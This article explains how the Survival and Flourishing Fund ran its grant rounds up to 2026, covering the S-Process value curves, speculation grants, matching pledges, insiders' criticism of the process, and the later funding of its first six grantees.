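The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $63.64 million in its 2026 Main Round, more than twice the top of its $14 million to $28 million estimate. SFF named Tallinn as the only funder when it invited applications, but Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Good Ventures, then joined him. The listed awards include about $29 million from Moskovitz and $34 million from Tallinn, so the round would have exceeded its estimate even without Moskovitz. About $9 million of Tallinn's share is conditional on recipients raising money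 elsewhere.

Tallinn had shared rounds with other funders before, but none had given nearly as much. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave just under $1 million across 2020 and 2021.

### Changes to the S-Process

SFF replaced the 2019 spreadsheet with a web application. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a related company led by Ethan Ashkie, develops the software and runs much of the operation. SFF advertised for an S-Process software engineer in 2024, at a salary starting at $250,000, in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

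The value curves became simpler to enter. A recommender gives the value of an organization's first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and, optionally, how the curve bends in between. The curve can stay level or fall but never rise. This works well for most budgets but poorly for some projects. If a laboratory needs a $200,000 machine, the first $100,000 may be worth little without the second, and a recommender cannot show that with a curve that never rises.

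By 2021, recommenders also voted on whether a colleague with a conflict of interest should be recused from evaluating an application. SFF had described no such rule in 2019. Any other enthusiastic recommender can still fund the application despite a recusal.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who both lead MIRI, among the Main Track recommenders. MIRI received a recommendation of $1,607,000, but only $46,000 came from the Main Track. The remaining $1,561,000 came from the Freedom Track, which had a separate panel. This is what one would expect if Bourgon and Soares had stood aside from evaluating MIRI, although SFF did not say whether they had.

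SFF had introduced these separate panels by 2024. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a Main Track, a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track, each with its own recommenders. The Freedom Track looks for ways to prevent concentrations of authority and to use AI to strengthen human freedom. The Fairness Track looks for ways to use AI to empower people who have little power. In 2025 and 2026 the Main Track had six recommenders and the other two had three each.

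The tracks did not divide the 2025 money as planned:

| Source of recommendations, 2025 | Estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track | $2–4 million | $1.8 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | | $3.58 million |

The three Freedom Track recommenders each directed an average of $4.7 million, compared with $2.5 million for the six on the Main Track. Recommenders could fund applications from any track and often did. Applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million, so the Freedom Track gave most of its money to other kinds of work.

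The Synthetic Mean Recommender is a simulated participant whose curves are the average of the real participants' curves. It partly offsets the S-Process's preference for projects with one strong supporter. FAR AI, an AI safety research group, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the average. PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships, got nothing from the average but $1,002,000 from the Freedom Track. Under pure averaging, PIBBSS might have received nothing, as organization Y did in the earlier example. The average accounted for only about a tenth of the money, so strong individual support still mattered more.

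The 2019 rounds could fund only charities, but by 2026 SFF also accepted applications from for-profit companies, offering either a grant or an investment. Individuals still needed a charity to sponsor them. For 2026 SFF added three smaller rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders and an estimated $2 million to $4 million.

### Speculation grants and matching pledges

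A full round takes six to eight months, which is too slow for an organization about to run out of money. Critch and Habryka designed speculation grants to deal with this. "Speculators" each have a budget for recommending faster grants, sometimes within a week of the request. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's early *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* lists a combined budget of about $4 million. By February 2025, about 40 Speculators had roughly $20 million between them, according to the Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*.

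Recommenders in the next S-Process round judge each speculation grant after the fact, and SFF adjusts the Speculator's budget accordingly:

new budget = old budget − grant + (assessed value of the grant × settlement rate)

The assessed value compares a speculation grant with the best dollar Tallinn gives in the round. The settlement rate is the total Tallinn sets aside to replenish budgets, divided by the assessed value of all speculation grants.

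In SFF's own example, a Speculator called Alice has a $200,000 budget and recommends a $50,000 grant, which leaves her with $150,000. That grant is later assessed in the round at $33,000. If the settlement rate is 3, SFF adds $99,000 to her budget, bringing it to $249,000. Alice never owns this money. If she is also a recommender, SFF removes her values from the calculation so she cannot grade her own grant.

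SFF subtracts a speculation grant from the amount later recommended in the main round, but the recipient never has to pay back any excess. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety had already been granted $433,911 when its main-round recommendation came to $289,000, so it kept the extra $144,911.

The system rewards Speculators for predicting what the next recommenders will like. That should discourage careless grants but could also discourage unusual ones. Speculators can still support projects those recommenders are unlikely to favor, but they risk shrinking their budgets.

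Speculators also became gatekeepers for the main round. An applicant needs a speculation grant to be guaranteed a place in it. A recommender can add an application without one, but over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. An organization therefore usually needs support from a Speculator first and then from a recommender.

In 2025 SFF introduced matching pledges, in which a funder promises to match outside donations at an agreed rate, up to a limit. At a rate of 1, for example, a recipient with a $100,000 pledge must raise $100,000 elsewhere to collect all of it. SFF wanted to encourage other donors and make recipients less dependent on its own rounds. Applicants who accepted pledges got a boost in the S-Process because the software counted the outside money as part of the benefit. Pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended in 2025.

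### Criticism from people inside the process

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who was a recommender in 2021, argued that the process rewarded organizations for asking for a lot of money, having a story that evaluators could easily follow, and knowing insiders.

The value curves help explain the first complaint. Suppose one organization asks for $100,000 and another asks for $400,000. A recommender values the first dollar to each at 10 and draws each curve as a straight line that reaches zero at the amount requested. If the recommender's money runs out when the next dollar is worth 5, the first organization receives $50,000, and the second receives $200,000 simply because it asked for more.

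A recommender can avoid this by deciding independently how much money would be useful. The funder can also give less weight to recommenders who accept large requests too readily. But both take time, and recommenders have many applications to read.

Insider ties are harder to remove from a process in which one person's enthusiasm can secure a grant. In the first half of 2021, Tallinn gave $898,000 to support Critch's own research at UC Berkeley. In 2026, Tallinn and Moskovitz gave $549,000 in general support to BERI, where Critch is a volunteer president. These awards show why recusal matters, though they do not establish favoritism.

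Mowshowitz served again in 2024 and 2025 despite his objections, so he presumably still thought the process worthwhile. He was also something of an insider by then, since Tallinn gave him an unconditional gift of $200,000 through the Initiative Committee in 2024.

In his 2026 conversation with Chen, Habryka said he was proud of the S-Process but thought SFF's small leadership group (Critch, Ashkie and Rogstad) had become risk-averse and too restrictive about what it would fund. He objected to a rule that, as he described it, permanently barred applicants for anything resembling advocacy of violence, even a joke told by a fictional character. He feared such rules would make people afraid to speak freely.

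His most serious complaint was that SFF had blocked speculation grants to all advocacy organizations. By his account, about 25 organizations had been led to expect money, and some relied on it because the main round was so slow. He guessed that the delayed grants totaled between $3 million and $10 million. The published transcript was edited by software, and Chen warns that it sometimes distorts what the speakers meant, so the details need some caution.

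The Main Round results suggest that SFF had not excluded advocacy altogether. PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, received $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz. But an award months later does not help a group that needed the money sooner to pay its staff.

Habryka also found the application confusing. He said applicants had to answer questions in several places, could lose a grant by forgetting one, and had to explain why they needed money quickly even if they did not. Chen, who had applied himself, called it the most complicated application process he had ever seen. SFF addresses only part of this criticism in its guidance for 2026. One form covers both the speculation grant and the main round, and applicants can edit it after submitting, but applicants to the three themed rounds must fill in a second form.

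SFF's guidance requires recommenders only to skim each application that has a speculation grant. This is less demanding than Habryka suggested. He thought it "insane" that SFF wanted every recommender to read every application when specialists could divide the work. But a biology specialist must still spend some time on applications about chip security, and with over a hundred awards in the 2026 Main Round, skimming alone is a lot of work.

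SFF is not known to have answered Habryka directly. In the update *What to Expect from SFC*, Ashkie discussed SFC's approach to risk and autonomy and its plans to improve its tools and processes. These subjects overlap with Habryka's complaints, but SFF does not present the update as a reply.

Habryka had a stake in the argument because he was planning a competing program, which would start with about $10 million and run every quarter. But he intended to keep SFF's central mechanism, in which the funder moves last. He objected mostly to the rules and administration that SFF had built around it.

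### The first six grantees after 2019

The six organizations from the first round had very different histories with SFF afterward. The table covers awards for their own work from 2020 to 2026, including matching pledges and Initiative Committee grants.

| Organization | Awards, 2020–2026 | Latest award |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, later Lightcone Infrastructure | $12,934,500 | 2026 |
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | $1,916,000 | 2026 |
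| Future of Life Institute | $510,000 | 2020 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | $465,000 | 2024 |
| 80,000 Hours | $392,000 | 2024 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | $145,000 | 2021 |

LessWrong grew into Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka leads, and received nearly four-fifths of this money. CFAR still received payments for Lightcone in 2023, but by the main 2024 round Lightcone received them itself as a separate organization. Lightcone also became a host for other projects.

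Lightcone's 2026 total of $3,682,000 was the largest in the Main Round, despite Habryka's public criticism of SFF. Most of it, $3,011,000, came from Moskovitz. Tallinn gave $178,000 plus a matching pledge of $493,000, about half of what he had offered the year before. He may have offered less because Moskovitz's money had already met Lightcone's most valuable needs.

SFF's funding for CFAR rose and then almost stopped. In late 2019, CFAR hoped for $225,000 a year from SFF. It received $254,000 in the second half of 2020, $1,207,000 in the first half of 2021, and $450,000 in 2022. Its only later award for its own work was $5,000 in 2026. CFAR still exists, but SFF is no longer a major funder.

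The Future of Life Institute, which received $510,000 in 2020, later became a funder, contributing to a round in the second half of 2023 and a 2024 round for hardware that could help enforce limits on AI chips. It gave about $2.5 million in those two rounds, four times what it had received from SFF's rounds since 2019. It remains active, and its projects for 2026 include an index that rates AI companies on safety.

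80,000 Hours received $180,000 in early 2020 and then nothing until a $12,000 grant in 2023. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd was a recommender in 2024, but the $200,000 it received that year came through the Initiative Committee, outside his round. In 2026, Chen named 80,000 Hours as a model for the kind of public-facing project he wanted to support.

GCRI's grants in 2020 were again large relative to its budget. They totaled $349,000, compared with the roughly $250,000 it had budgeted for all of 2019. Later awards were much smaller: $48,000 in 2021, $15,000 in 2022 and $53,000 in 2024.

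The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk received $145,000 in 2021. The table omits another $57,000 that BERI received across 2020 and 2021 for its collaboration with the Centre. The Centre and GCRI may have found other funders or stopped applying, so the lack of later awards does not mean that either has closed. Cambridge still received $280,000 from Tallinn in 2024 for a separately listed program on the future of AI.
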